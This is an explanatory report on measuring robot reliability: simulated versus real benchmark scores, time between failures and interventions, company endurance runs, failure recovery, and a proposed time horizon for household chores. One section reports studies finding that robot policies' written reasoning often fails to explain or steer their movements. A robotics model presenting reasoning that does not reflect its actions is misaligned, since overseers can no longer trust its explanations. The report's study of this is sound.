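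### Why simulated and real results don't mix

All these benchmark wins were in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real arms, but they stopped after it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged equipment. Astra fully completed one of the 33 real trials they kept. OpenWAM-α, a trained policy, scored 11.9% in simulation to Astra's 22.5%, but it completed 24.4% of the official real-world test. The 33 trials are a selected sample, so they don't establish Astra's true success rate, but the simulated ranking did not indicate that Astra would have these problems on real arms.

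The three trained policies for which Zhang and colleagues list real results all scored higher on RoboDojo's real track than on its simulated one. The two tracks contain different tasks, and no fixed factor converts one score into the other, so a reader can't estimate a real score by simply lowering the simulated one.

Time is one reason for the difference, because a simulator can stop the physics while a model computes its next action. In one of the Galbot Team's walking tests, 30 seconds of simulated movement took 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. A real humanoid could not wait mid-step. Delays are a problem even for a robot arm on a table. Leet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon took so long to respond between movements that the motors sometimes overheated from holding the arms up.

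Real equipment is also less exact because arms sag under their own weight and cameras drift out of alignment. Some mistakes are permanent, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shoots out of reach. Leet and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models on six RoboDojo tasks with real arms, 20 times per task, and added software that blocked large, sudden movements. The models had 40 actions per run, compared with 100 calls in the simulated tests.

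The best models scored between 45% and 48% on real robots. These scores are average partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable to the 51.6% that Astra achieved in simulation by writing programs, which counts only finished tasks. Full completion on the real robots was relatively rare, though the five strongest models stacked bowls successfully in at least 70% of runs. The hardest task was standing two bottles upright. In six of 180 runs, the nine models stood one bottle upright, and they never managed both. Astra graded all the runs from video, including its own.

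With more time, a general-purpose model can do much better on real robot arms. Leet and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, including assembly and towel folding. Each attempt took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Leet and colleagues calculate that the best score on their real-world tasks doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026, with an interval from 36 to 60 days. This is not comparable to the doubling time of METR's horizon, because a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the top of the scale, while a horizon can keep growing as long as there are longer tasks to test.

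## Time between failures in robots that run continuously

In most robot benchmarks, every object goes back to its starting place before each attempt. A robot working in a factory or laundry instead starts each job with whatever disorder the last one left. Its owner mainly wants to know how much work it completes and how often somebody has to help it.

### Throughput and time between interventions

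Throughput is the number of jobs a robot completes per hour. Mean time between failures is its operating time divided by the number of failures in that time. Interventions per hour measures how often a person has to step in, and dividing one hour by that number gives the mean time between interventions. Some failures don't need an intervention, such as when a robot drops a napkin and picks up the next one.

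Tommoro Robotics measured both throughput and interventions in *Habilis-β* (2026). Each robot policy worked for an hour, and testers recorded an intervention whenever the policy exceeded the time limit for a job or an operator had to stop it. In the real-world test, a humanoid robot took objects from two bins and dropped them into boxes on a moving conveyor. Tommoro's policy completed 124 jobs and needed about 26 interventions, or one every 137 seconds. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 19 jobs and needed about 78 interventions.

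π0.5 improved to 79 jobs and about 38 interventions after Tommoro trained it on unstructured play and on recordings of many jobs done in a row. Ordinary demonstrations stop at the first success, so they rarely show a robot what to do when the objects have drifted out of place.

The company's simulated tests show how a policy can do better on one measure and worse on the other:

| Simulated policy | Jobs per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
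|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β, slower version | 250.5 | 72.4 seconds | 76.8% |
| Habilis-β, faster version | 572.6 | 39.2 seconds | 78.5% |
| π0.5 | 120.5 | 30.5 seconds | 47.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 1.2 | 20.4 seconds | 0.5% |

The faster version of Habilis-β learned from demonstrations in which Tommoro had sped up the movements through empty space. It failed at about the same share of jobs as the slower version, but it attempted more than twice as many per hour, so it needed help nearly twice as often. A factory with an attendant would probably prefer the faster version, while an owner who has to come home whenever the robot needs help would prefer the slower one.

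The bottom row shows a weakness of the measure. GR00T N1.5 almost never finished a job, yet its time between interventions was two thirds of π0.5's. The time limits for the three simulated tasks were 15, 15 and 30 seconds, so even a robot that did nothing would have averaged about 20 seconds between interventions. Longer limits would have raised that minimum, so times between interventions are not comparable across tests with different limits.

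Robots, like coding agents, sometimes need human help for reasons other than failure. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot in Korea that takes longer per piece than a person. In a projection over a full shift, the robot overtakes the person after about an hour because the person takes a 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of work. But an operator still has to load and remove material every 12 to 15 minutes. Counting each visit as an intervention would give the robot four or five interventions an hour even when nothing went wrong.

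One solution is to count the person's time separately. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compares two methods for robots to practise without resets. The researchers stopped the clock while a person helped and logged that time separately. The better method produced 1.20 successes per minute of robot time and the other 1.05, a fairly small difference. The better method needed 2.3 seconds of human time per success and the other 10.4, though the researchers attribute most of the 10.4 seconds to causes other than the method.

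### The chance of a shift without a failure

If the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's first model of software agents, the chance that a robot works for *t* hours without a failure is

*P* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is its mean time between failures. A robot that fails every two hours on average has an e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure. That is about one shift in 55. Even a run of two hours, equal to the mean, has only a 37% chance of being free of failures, and half of all runs fail within 83 minutes.

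| Mean time between failures | One hour without a failure | Eight hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 61% | 1.8% | under 0.001% |
| 8 hours | 88% | 37% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 96% | 72% | 37% |
| 156 hours | 99% | 95% | 86% |

A robot needs a mean time between failures of about 156 hours, or nearly 20 eight-hour shifts, to have a 95% chance of finishing any one shift without failing.

The evidence on whether robots have a constant hazard rate is mixed. In *Practice Is Not Free*, the robot's attempts to place an object succeeded 8 times out of 13 right after a failed placement and 28 times out of 47 overall. Failures therefore did not seem to cluster, although 13 attempts are too few to rule out clustering. Over longer periods, wear and heat may matter more. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) found that hardware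 errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of operation in a day. Hardware problems such as an imprecise grip caused 11 of the paper's 20 recorded failures. An hour-long test would not show the increase in errors, so a forecast for a full shift based on such a test would be too optimistic.

Reliability also varies between robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 9,834 attempts by a fleet of 96 robots. Two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most of theirs. The 30 fault incidents affected only 22 robots. The fleet-wide mean may therefore be a poor guide to how often a particular robot will need help.

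### Runs that end before anything fails

A robot that never fails during a test has no measured mean time between failures, because the formula divides by the number of failures, which is zero. The test still gives a lower limit. If the true mean is *m*, the chance of a failure-free run of *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*m*), which is below 5% when *m* is less than *T*/ln 20, or about a third of *T*. The run therefore rules out any mean shorter than that at 95% confidence.

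Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π\*0.6* that a robot running Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 policy made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. If nothing stopped the robot in that time, the run supports a mean of at least 4.3 hours between stoppages. A robot with a mean of exactly 4.3 hours would finish only about one in six eight-hour shifts without stopping, so the run doesn't show that the robot can reliably work a full shift. To show a mean of at least eight hours, a robot would have to run for 24 hours without stopping.

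Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before the robot fails. The hours in a censored run still count as operating time. Suppose one robot fails after two hours, another fails after five, and a third is still working when the test ends after ten hours. Leaving out the third robot gives a mean of 3.5 hours. Treating the end of the test as a failure gives 5.7 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, the correct estimate is all 17 hours divided by the two failures, or 8.5 hours.

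*HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) applies the same idea to individual jobs. This benchmark simulates seven factory tasks without resetting the scene between jobs. If a run ends while the robot is still carrying a crate to the conveyor, the benchmark records the job as unfinished rather than as a success or a failure. Leaving unfinished jobs out of the timing figures could favour a policy that completes the easy jobs quickly but is still working on the hard ones when time runs out.

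The benchmark also uses whole runs, rather than individual jobs, as the unit for statistics. Jobs in one run share a scene, so a badly placed container can disrupt the next ten jobs. Hundreds of jobs in a single run are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials. Holiday Robotics has not yet compared policies on the seven tasks, so nobody knows how many runs are needed to tell two policies apart.

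Another problem is that companies choose which runs to publish. A robot with a mean of 4.3 hours has a 5% chance of lasting 13 hours. A company that made 14 separate attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one such run. If it published only that run, the calculation above would be misleading.

### Endurance runs by robot companies

The longest of these runs took place in May 2026, when three Figure 03 humanoids sorted packages for 200 hours (heise online, *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*). The table compares this run with three others, including the day of napkin folding (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). The figures for mean time between stoppages are lower limits at 95% confidence, assuming that no robot stopped or needed help.

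| Robot and task | Length | Failures reported | Human help reported | Mean time between stoppages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π\*0.6, espresso drinks | 13 hours | no count | no count | at least 4.3 hours | Amin and colleagues |
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | 24 hours | about 0.6% of napkins | none | at least 8 hours | Robotics & Automation News |
| Figure, sorting packages | 1 hour | about 5% of packages | no count | at least 20 minutes | Rivière and Denain |
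| Three Figure 03 robots, sorting packages | 200 hours | no hardware failures, some dropped packages | no count | at least 67 hours | heise online |

The espresso run is the hardest to interpret. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), the robot made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours, so the 13 hours may leave out pauses. The announcement doesn't give the number of drinks, how many went wrong or how often somebody refilled the machine. In separate tests, the robot made a double espresso without a serious mistake in at least 90% of attempts, with a limit of 200 seconds each. At one attempt every 200 seconds, 13 hours would allow 234 attempts, and a 90% success rate would mean about 23 failures, so "straight" probably means that the robot kept working even if some drinks went wrong.

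Robotics & Automation News reports that Dyna Robotics' robot folded more than 700 napkins in a day-long run, while *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) gives the total as more than 850. With either total, the 99.4% success rate implies a mean time between failures of about five hours, counting each bad fold as a failure. The mean time between interventions was probably at least eight hours, since nobody had to step in during the run. Dyna's robots also work up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise online, but the published success rate of over 99% comes from internal tests.

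The footage of Figure's one-hour run was uncut, which is unusual for a robot demonstration. Rivière and Denain report that the robot occasionally struggled but recovered, and that it was roughly four times slower than an average worker. The claimed 95% accuracy does not distinguish packages the robot mishandled from packages that needed a person.

By 2026 Figure's robots were much faster. In a ten-hour contest before the long run, a robot sorted 12,732 packages and a human intern sorted 12,924. The three robots then sorted 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. Figure had planned to stop after eight hours but continued because nothing had failed, and at one point it meant to carry on until a robot broke down, according to OODA Loop. Extending a run doesn't bias the estimate if the company counts every hour and every failure, because under a constant hazard rate a failure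 is as likely in an extra hour as in an earlier one. Figure also streamed the run live, so it could not have hidden an early breakdown.

The robots sometimes dropped a package on the floor or set one down incorrectly on the belt, but the claim of "no failures" excludes these errors because Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, did not count them as failures. If they affected one package in a thousand, there was an error every 48 minutes on average. No single robot worked for 200 hours, because each battery lasts about four hours and the robots took turns working and charging. The limit of 67 hours therefore applies to the three robots' combined working time.

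The run also took place at Figure's headquarters (Humanoid.guide, *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*), not at a customer's warehouse. Figure's earlier claims about customer work are a reason for caution, because Fortune (2025) found that the company's partnership with BMW was far more modest than Adcock's comments had suggested. Until sometime in March 2025, a Figure robot at BMW's South Carolina factory had operated only during off-hours.

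In one of two other long runs made public in November 2026, Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts for a full eight-hour shift at the company's car factory (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). Their success rate had risen from 90.2% in March to 98% by July. Converting a success rate into a time between failures requires knowing the pace of the work. At 98%, a robot that handles one part a minute fails about every 50 minutes, and one that handles a part every ten seconds fails about every eight minutes.

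In the other run, six AgiBot robots worked for 24 hours in an operating convenience store in Shanghai. Two of the six did not perform well enough to be kept on, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). As with the 96-robot fleet, an average for the whole group would hide differences between the robots.

### Warehouse picking above 99%

Warehouse robots have a much longer record. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such deployments are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

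Even these rates leave people a lot of work. At 800,000 boxes a week, a 1% failure rate means 8,000 failed boxes, and a 0.1% rate means 800. *HolidayFactory 1.0* cites an earlier picking system, Dex-Net 4.0, that averaged more than 300 picks an hour. At 300 picks an hour, a robot that is 99% reliable fails about every 20 minutes, and one that is 99.9% reliable fails about every three hours and 20 minutes.

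Warehouses can tolerate this because help is close by and most failures do little harm. Amazon's picking robot Vulcan calls a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start unloading. People can also help remotely. One company that uses Physical Intelligence's models for its customers has a remote intervention team, and it told Physical Intelligence that a newer model had made the team's work less tiring. A customer who sees only the packed orders might not know how often that team steps in.

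### Why a long shift is not a long task

METR doesn't add up the lengths of separable jobs. Under that rule, Figure's 200 hours of handling packages count as a three-second task done 249,560 times, because what the robot did with the first package didn't affect how it handled the hundredth.

The run is still strong evidence about reliability on that one job. If no package caused a stoppage, the chance of a stoppage per package is at most about one in 83,000, at 95% confidence. We can't infer from this that the robot could do a chore of several hundred steps with almost no risk of failure, because each step can require a different movement and the robot practised only a few.

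Some repeated work lies between these extremes. In one *HolidayFactory 1.0* task, the robot moves containers from a stack to the lanes of a rack, and the lanes fill up as it works. The robot has to adapt to the containers already moved, but it doesn't need to remember how they got there. Making espresso has more steps that depend on earlier ones, from grinding the beans to serving the cup, but each drink still takes only a few minutes.

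### What self-driving cars taught about intervention counts

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles driven and their disengagements, the times when the software gave up control or the safety driver took over. News coverage often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

The ranking was unreliable because only takeovers required for safety counted, and each company judged for itself which ones those were. A company could also get better figures by testing on quiet, familiar roads instead of difficult city streets. Counting takeovers may even have given safety drivers a reason to delay when they should have taken over promptly. Waymo and Cruise both publicly criticised using the figures to compare companies, although theirs were among the best.

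Robot companies have even more freedom, because they choose the task, the objects and what counts as a failure. Two companies' times between interventions would be comparable only if both robots did the same work under the same time limits and someone outside the companies counted every time a person helped.

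## Reasoning and recovery from failure in robots

People often have to step in because a robot made an error that it didn't notice or couldn't fix. A robot that checks the results of its actions, and tries again when one goes wrong, needs less help. Software agents can use error messages and tests for these checks, but a robot has to rely mostly on its cameras and joint sensors.

### Fetching a cup

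*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides a robot's work among three layers. System 2, usually a large general-purpose model with supporting software, interprets the request, chooses what to do next and checks the result. System 1 consists of skills such as grasping, which can be learned policies or ordinary programs. System 0 controls the motors and keeps the body stable. System 0 typically runs 50 to 1,000 times a second, and System 1's control skills 5 to 200 times a second. A leading model acting as System 2 may take a few seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision.

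Suppose someone asks such a robot to bring a red cup to the dining table. System 2 splits the job into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup. It calls a vision program to find the cup and records where and when the program detected it. It then calls a grasping skill and checks a new image to make sure the gripper is holding the cup. After placing the cup, it checks that it is standing in the right place on the table.

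If the person interrupts to ask for the blue cup instead, System 2 has to cancel the grasp and confirm that the arm has stopped before sending a conflicting command, because the arm may still be moving after a request to cancel.

Suppose the grasping skill reports success on the blue cup, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The arm made every movement as commanded, but the gripper missed. System 2 attributes the miss to the cup's handle, which hid the gripper's target point. Because repeating the first grasp would probably fail again, System 2 views the cup from another side and tries a different grasp.

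The robot therefore has to check four things: whether the skill accepted the command, whether the movement ended, whether the cup is in the gripper, and whether this is the cup the person wanted. The missed grasp passes only the first two checks. A perfect grasp of the red cup would now pass the first three but fail the last. The robot also has to repeat some checks, because a cup it grasped a minute ago may have slipped.

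A single image can't always show whether a grasp is secure, because an object between the fingers may still be resting on the shelf. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiMuRe*, a system for recovering from failures, use a test based on movement. The gripper moves more than 2.5 cm, and the software compares its displacement with the object's:

*e* = ‖(*c* − *c*₀) − (*g* − *g*₀)‖

Here *c*₀ and *c* are the positions of the object's centre before and after the movement, and *g*₀ and *g* are those of the gripper. If the object moves with the gripper, *e* is close to zero, and the system accepts values below 3.5 cm. A gripper that moved 3 cm and left the object behind would also pass this part of the test, so the system also requires a plausible gripper opening and signs that nothing else is supporting the object. If the camera can't see well enough, the grasp counts as unconfirmed.

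General-purpose models are still poor at judging whether they have finished a task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test on ten simulated tabletop tasks in which the robots' tools no longer revealed whether a task had succeeded, so the agents had to decide for themselves when to stop. This lowered the mean scores of two systems from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1.

### Reasoning before and during movement

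*Do What You Say* (2025) gives two reasons for adding a chain of thought to a robot policy: on long tasks, a standard policy accumulates errors and has trouble breaking a complex instruction into actions. Before moving, a policy with a chain of thought might write that the cup is behind the bowl, that it should pick up the cup next, and that the hand has to move up and to the left.

Zawalski and colleagues (2024) introduced this training in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They added written plans, subtasks, movements and object positions to existing robot demonstrations, and the policy learned to produce this text before acting. The training used no new robot data, and the policy's success rate on tasks that required generalisation was 28 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA, then a leading open policy. In 2025, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 combined a planning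 model with an action model that could write short thoughts between movements.

Newer systems can also reason while the robot moves. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes one, uni-robot-agent, whose model continues reasoning while a skill runs. With this overlap, the system was between 5% and 74% faster on five tasks, each attempted once. Swapping two T-shaped blocks took 12.5 minutes instead of 34.7, though the system's developers don't attribute all the time saved to the overlap. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2 can stop reasoning and cancel pending commands when a user interrupts.

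In most layered systems, the upper model sends a short instruction to the policy that controls the motors, and the policy can follow only the kinds of instruction it learned in training. *RoboThink* (2026) instead sends the agent's feedback through a separate channel that only the action part of the policy reads. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* combines a written correction with evidence from the cameras, a record of earlier attempts and the movement the policy was about to make. A small added network called an adapter uses this combination to adjust the policy's internal calculations. The same instruction to realign a coffee filter can then produce different movements depending on how the filter is sitting.

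More guidance doesn't always help. Researchers on the same project trained one version of the policy to follow only the whole task instruction, and another to also follow a current subtask chosen by a separate model. On 12 simulated household tasks, the version trained without subtasks finished 55 of 120 runs, and the version trained with them finished 37. The second version still finished 36 when the researchers removed its subtask prompts, so the prompts made almost no difference, and most of the loss probably came from the change in training.

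### Delays while the world moves

*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain when a simulator pauses while they compute. Its 60 simulated tasks, such as closing a valve when a liquid changes colour or pressing an emergency stop soon after a warning, all have time limits. Each model attempted each task ten times at the easiest level, with the simulator paused while the model computed. In a second set of runs, the simulator advanced by the model's computing time before each new action took effect.

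| Model | Finished in time, world paused | Finished in time, world running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| OpenWAM-α, trained on 45 of the tasks | 10.0% | 3.8% |

People operating the simulated robot by remote control met the time limits in 96% of runs, so the tasks can be done in time. The limits hurt Gemini less than Astra, partly because Gemini's successful runs took a median of three turns and Astra's took six. The trained π0.5 policy was fast enough to keep most of its successes, but it completed none of the 15 tasks left out of its training. A robot's owner would currently have to choose between a slow model that can attempt new tasks and a fast policy that works only on familiar ones.

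Faster computing would remove much of the delay. When Zhao, Hu and colleagues raised Astra's assumed output speed from 35 to 3,000 tokens a second, its success rate rose from 5.7% to 18.0%, almost as high as when the world was paused while it computed. But Astra would still fail four fifths of the tasks with no delay.

Astra and Opus 5.5 failed one chemistry task in different ways. The robot had to close a valve when the liquid in a flask turned pale pink. Astra closed it too late, after the liquid had turned strongly pink. In one run, Opus 5.5 knocked the valve shut after adding 0.7 ml of the required 18 ml, and in another it reacted on time but missed the lever. Faster computing might have helped Astra close the valve on time, but it would not have made Opus 5.5's movements more accurate.

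Delay can also make a robot more dangerous without lowering its completion rate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a simulated city-navigation test in which collisions increased about twelvefold when the world kept moving while the robots reasoned. The robots reached their destinations about as often, but the share of runs completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

Longer reasoning is a poor way to correct some errors. People start to tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object begins to slip, far sooner than a large model can answer, so a robot's lower control layers have to respond when a cup slips. Longer reasoning may not help much on slower tasks either. In one simulated test, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to extra-high increased its success rate only from 72.7% to 74.5%, while its responses took 2.6 times as long.

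### Written reasons that don't explain the movement

A written plan can be wrong about the scene. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test in which the best general-purpose model recognised only 43% of the questions that it could not answer from its observations, while people recognised 91%. A robot with the same weakness might plan to fetch a cup from a closed cupboard without checking that the cup is there.

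A plan can also describe the scene correctly but have little to do with the movement that follows. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a policy's performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy chose its action. In the paper's example, a self-driving car changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the tree really is the reason, the car should stay in its lane when the researchers remove the tree from the image.

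In a comparison on 200 scenes, a driving model's planned path often improved after reinforcement learning, even when its explanation didn't match the scene or a person preferred the explanation from before the training. Rewarding the model only for good driving therefore doesn't ensure good explanations. When Foutter and colleagues also rewarded consistency between the scene, the explanation and the action, the policy responded 1.6 times as well as a leading policy to rare scenes with altered details. These results are for driving, and household robots may differ.

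*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested whether written reasoning affects a robot's actions by replacing the chain of thought in DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms, during runs. The policy succeeded 89% of the time with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. Edits to the text changed the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of cases, but the changes didn't reliably follow the new text, so a person who corrects such a policy's written plan can't count on the robot to move accordingly.

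This result is compatible with the 2024 gain. Learning to write out plans may teach a policy useful things about objects and subtasks even if it later makes little use of the text, and the two studies used different policies and tasks. But the result weakens the case for treating a robot's chain of thought as an explanation of a failure.

### Correct diagnosis and later success

Yi and colleagues tested recovery by disturbing simulated robot arms mid-task. The simulator might move or tip over an object, make it slip from the gripper, push the arm or shift the object's target location. The robots ran 30 fixed task programs, which already included some checks and retries.

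DiMuRe adds up to three levels of recovery. It first tries to reuse a recorded grasp, shifted to the object's new position. If that fails, it can use ready-made recovery skills, such as working out a new grasp from the object's shape. In the full version, a language model can also write new code after the original program ends.

The original programs finished 58.7% of the 801 cases with a planned disturbance. Adding the first two levels raised this to 77.7%, and adding the language model raised it to 81.9%. In about a fifth of the cases, the simulator never applied the disturbance, for example because the robot did not reach the state that triggers it. The percentages include these cases, so they are not success rates after an actual disturbance.

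The headline results also leave out 90 cases in which the destination moved by 6 cm. In those cases, the first two levels reduced the number of finished tasks from 79 to 67, whereas they raised it from 49 to 77 when the destination moved by 12 cm. The original programs could handle most small shifts by themselves, so intervening could rescue few tasks but disrupt many. With the omitted cases included, the success rate still rises from 61.6% to 77.3%.

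Yi and colleagues could identify the first fault in 161 runs from video and the simulator's records. DiMuRe responded to 126 of these faults by raising an alarm or adjusting its target. It correctly identified the type of fault and the object's role in only 57. The robot finished the task in 54 of those 57 runs (95%).

DiMuRe's high success rate after correct diagnosis may partly reflect which faults are easy to recognise and repair. More than half of its correct diagnoses were of a moved destination, which it recognised in 30 of 36 cases. When the state of the target object had changed, it diagnosed none of the 57 cases correctly, but it still responded in 34 of them and finished the task in 28. A robot can often aim at an object's new position without working out what happened to it.

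Recovery at the first two levels took an average of 1.8 seconds in the runs that used it, compared with 63 seconds at the third level, the language model. The full version finished 34 more tasks than the version without the language model, or one extra success for about every five and a half minutes the language model spent on recovery. The full version also had 400 extra movement steps, so the language model may not account for all the extra successes.

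### Recovering and still running out of time

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes three simulated household runs in which the trained policy recovered without its correction system. In one, the robot dropped a boxing glove on the way to the washing machine, bent down to pick it up and finished the wash. In another, it picked up a fallen ear of corn and kept carrying it. In the third, it adjusted its grip on an upside-down bottle and passed it from one hand to the other. The training demonstrations for these tasks didn't include such recoveries.

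The glove run succeeded, but the corn and bottle runs reached their time limits after long periods of retrying. All three would count under a score for recovering objects, but only the glove run would count as a full success. These runs are examples selected by the researchers, so they don't show how often the policy recovers.

The project also compared three ways of delivering a correction, using the same 12 simulated tasks for each. The percentages below cover only runs in which the system detected trouble:

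| How the correction reaches the robot | Physical condition restored | Next meaningful step completed within a fixed period | Whole task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated instruction | 46% | 25% | 39% |
| Calculated hand movement | 52% | 29% | 45% |
| Adjustment inside the policy | 55% | 34% | 44% |

More runs finished the task than completed the next step in time because the final column counts tasks finished at any point before the run ended. Adjusting the policy restored the physical condition most often, but calculating the hand movements led to slightly more finished tasks. Judging by the percentages, each method had only about 70 runs, so the difference in finished tasks is one or two runs. It is clearer that in roughly half the runs the robot never restored the condition it needed.

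The strongest evidence for guided recovery comes from a real robot making pour-over coffee. Researchers tested how well it retried two steps after a failed grasp: placing the filter on the cup and removing it later. After the robot returned to an earlier position, its original policy completed the first step in 14 of 100 retries and the second in 8 of 100. Adding a small adapter that took account of the failed attempt raised these figures to 94 and 82.

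The low scores for plain retries make sense because a policy that sees almost the same scene tends to repeat almost the same movement. A record of earlier mistakes can lead a software agent to make more of them, but this adapter was trained on examples of successful corrections. The tests covered two steps of one familiar task and started after the robot had already moved back, so they don't show how well the method would work on a new kind of failure.

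### What a robot cannot undo

After a failed attempt, a coding agent can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A robot can move its arm back to an earlier position, but the objects stay where the attempt left them. In the household simulations, a cart tipped over, a lamp fell into a gap between pieces of furniture, and pieces of food scattered into a sink. Each failure created a new and often harder task that was not part of the robot's original assignment.

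A robot's reach also limits its recovery. The robot may recognise that the lamp has fallen and plan correctly to pick it up, but its arm may be too short or its gripper too wide for the gap. Better reasoning can't fix this, though it might lead the robot to ask for help sooner.

Even a successful recovery can cause a later step to fail. If a robot picks up a dropped cup by its rim, it may be unable to set the cup down on a crowded shelf. The robot has to check both that it is holding the cup and that its new grasp suits the next step.

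Retrying is also risky when the robot doesn't know whether its first attempt worked. Suppose it sends a dispenser a command to pour water and gets no reply before a time limit. The dispenser may have failed, or it may have poured the water without sending a confirmation, in which case a second command could overfill the cup. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends checking what happened to the first command and looking at the scene again before repeating it.

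The robot has to prevent permanent damage, such as a broken cup or a burnt-out motor, so the report recommends enforcing limits on force and speed in a control layer below the large model. An emergency stop then works even if the model is still reasoning or has misunderstood the scene.

The robot's body also changes as it works. As motors heat up, the same command can produce a weaker or later movement, so a retry that would have worked earlier in the day may fail. In one simulated study that the report cites, the most severe changes to cameras, calibration, motor response and gripper pads cut the average success rate of eight policies from 93.2% to 50.9%.

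### How to count recoveries

A single recovery rate hides too much. DiMuRe's results for its first two levels show what a fuller account could include:

| What to count | DiMuRe without the language model |
|---|---|
| Faults that drew a response | 126 of 161 |
| Faults correctly diagnosed | 57 of 161 |
| Failed tasks turned into successes | 159 of 331 |
| Successful tasks turned into failures | 7 of 470 |
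| Average time in recovery, when used | 1.8 seconds |
| False alarms | not measured |
| New physical damage | not reported |

The first two rows use only faults that the researchers could identify independently, because a robot's own error log leaves out every error the robot did not detect. The next two rows compare the same cases with and without recovery, which shows whether the robot would have succeeded without it.

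Evaluators should count an error as repaired only if the robot can continue with the task. For example, picking up an ear of corn is a partial repair if the robot's grip prevents the next step. Evaluators should also report how many tasks the robot finishes within the original time limit, since recovery uses time that later steps may need.

Recovery time should include failed attempts and time spent looking or reasoning. Otherwise, a robot that quickly repairs a few easy errors but spends ten minutes on each hard one before giving up would appear to recover fast. DiMuRe's average includes failures, but its logs don't record routine monitoring time separately.

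False alarms matter because most steps go well. Suppose a robot makes an error on 20 of 1,000 steps and notices 16 of those errors. If its monitor also raises a false alarm on 3% of the 980 correct steps, the robot stops needlessly about 29 times, nearly twice for every real error it catches. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a calculation that, for robots that stop and reset at every alarm, needless resets would outweigh the benefit of stopping early once the false alarm rate passed a threshold between 2.0% and 3.3%, even with an otherwise ideal detector.

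Evaluators should separately count any new damage a robot causes while trying to recover, and describe how serious it was. Suppose two robots each make ten errors while clearing tables. The first repairs eight but breaks a glass during a retry. The second repairs six, asks for help with four and breaks nothing. The first has the higher repair rate and needs less help, but many owners would prefer the second.

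## A time horizon for household chores

Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for a robot that handles objects. Such a horizon would show how long a chore the robot can finish, which counts of its recoveries and breakages don't. METR's driving horizon is the closest. In its 2025 study of other domains, METR listed RLBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, only as a possible future experiment. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues again concerns abilities relevant to AI research. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends measuring a robot's work in the time a skilled person would need, as METR does for software, but reports no such measurement. One obstacle is that few benchmarks state how long their tasks take people, as *The Horizon Gap* points out.

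Published results allow a crude estimate for simulated housework. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied 200 demonstrations of each of its 100 tasks. The demonstrations total about 1,950 hours, an average of just under six minutes each. One leading system finished 45.4% of its runs. If every task took six minutes and the success curve had METR's typical *β* of 0.6, that system's 50% horizon would be a little under five minutes.

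That figure is a weak guide to real chores. It is based on how long a person takes to do the tasks by operating the simulated robot by remote control, which is usually much slower than working by hand. The system had also trained on demonstrations of the same tasks. Nobody seems to have measured *β* for housework.

A proper measurement could reuse several existing methods. The rest of the design below is a proposal that nobody has tested.

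| Part of the measure | What exists | What is new in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | surveys of what people want, and benchmark tasks chosen for variety | a random sample of what households actually do |
| Homes | simulated homes kept out of training | 40 real homes that the robot has never entered |
| Human time | METR's procedure for software | people who do the same chore by hand in the same home |
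| Success rule | written criteria for six chores by Rivière and Denain | automatic failure for breakage, and two time limits |
| Help | the advice to fix and count it in advance | a list of what is allowed, with any other help counted as failure |
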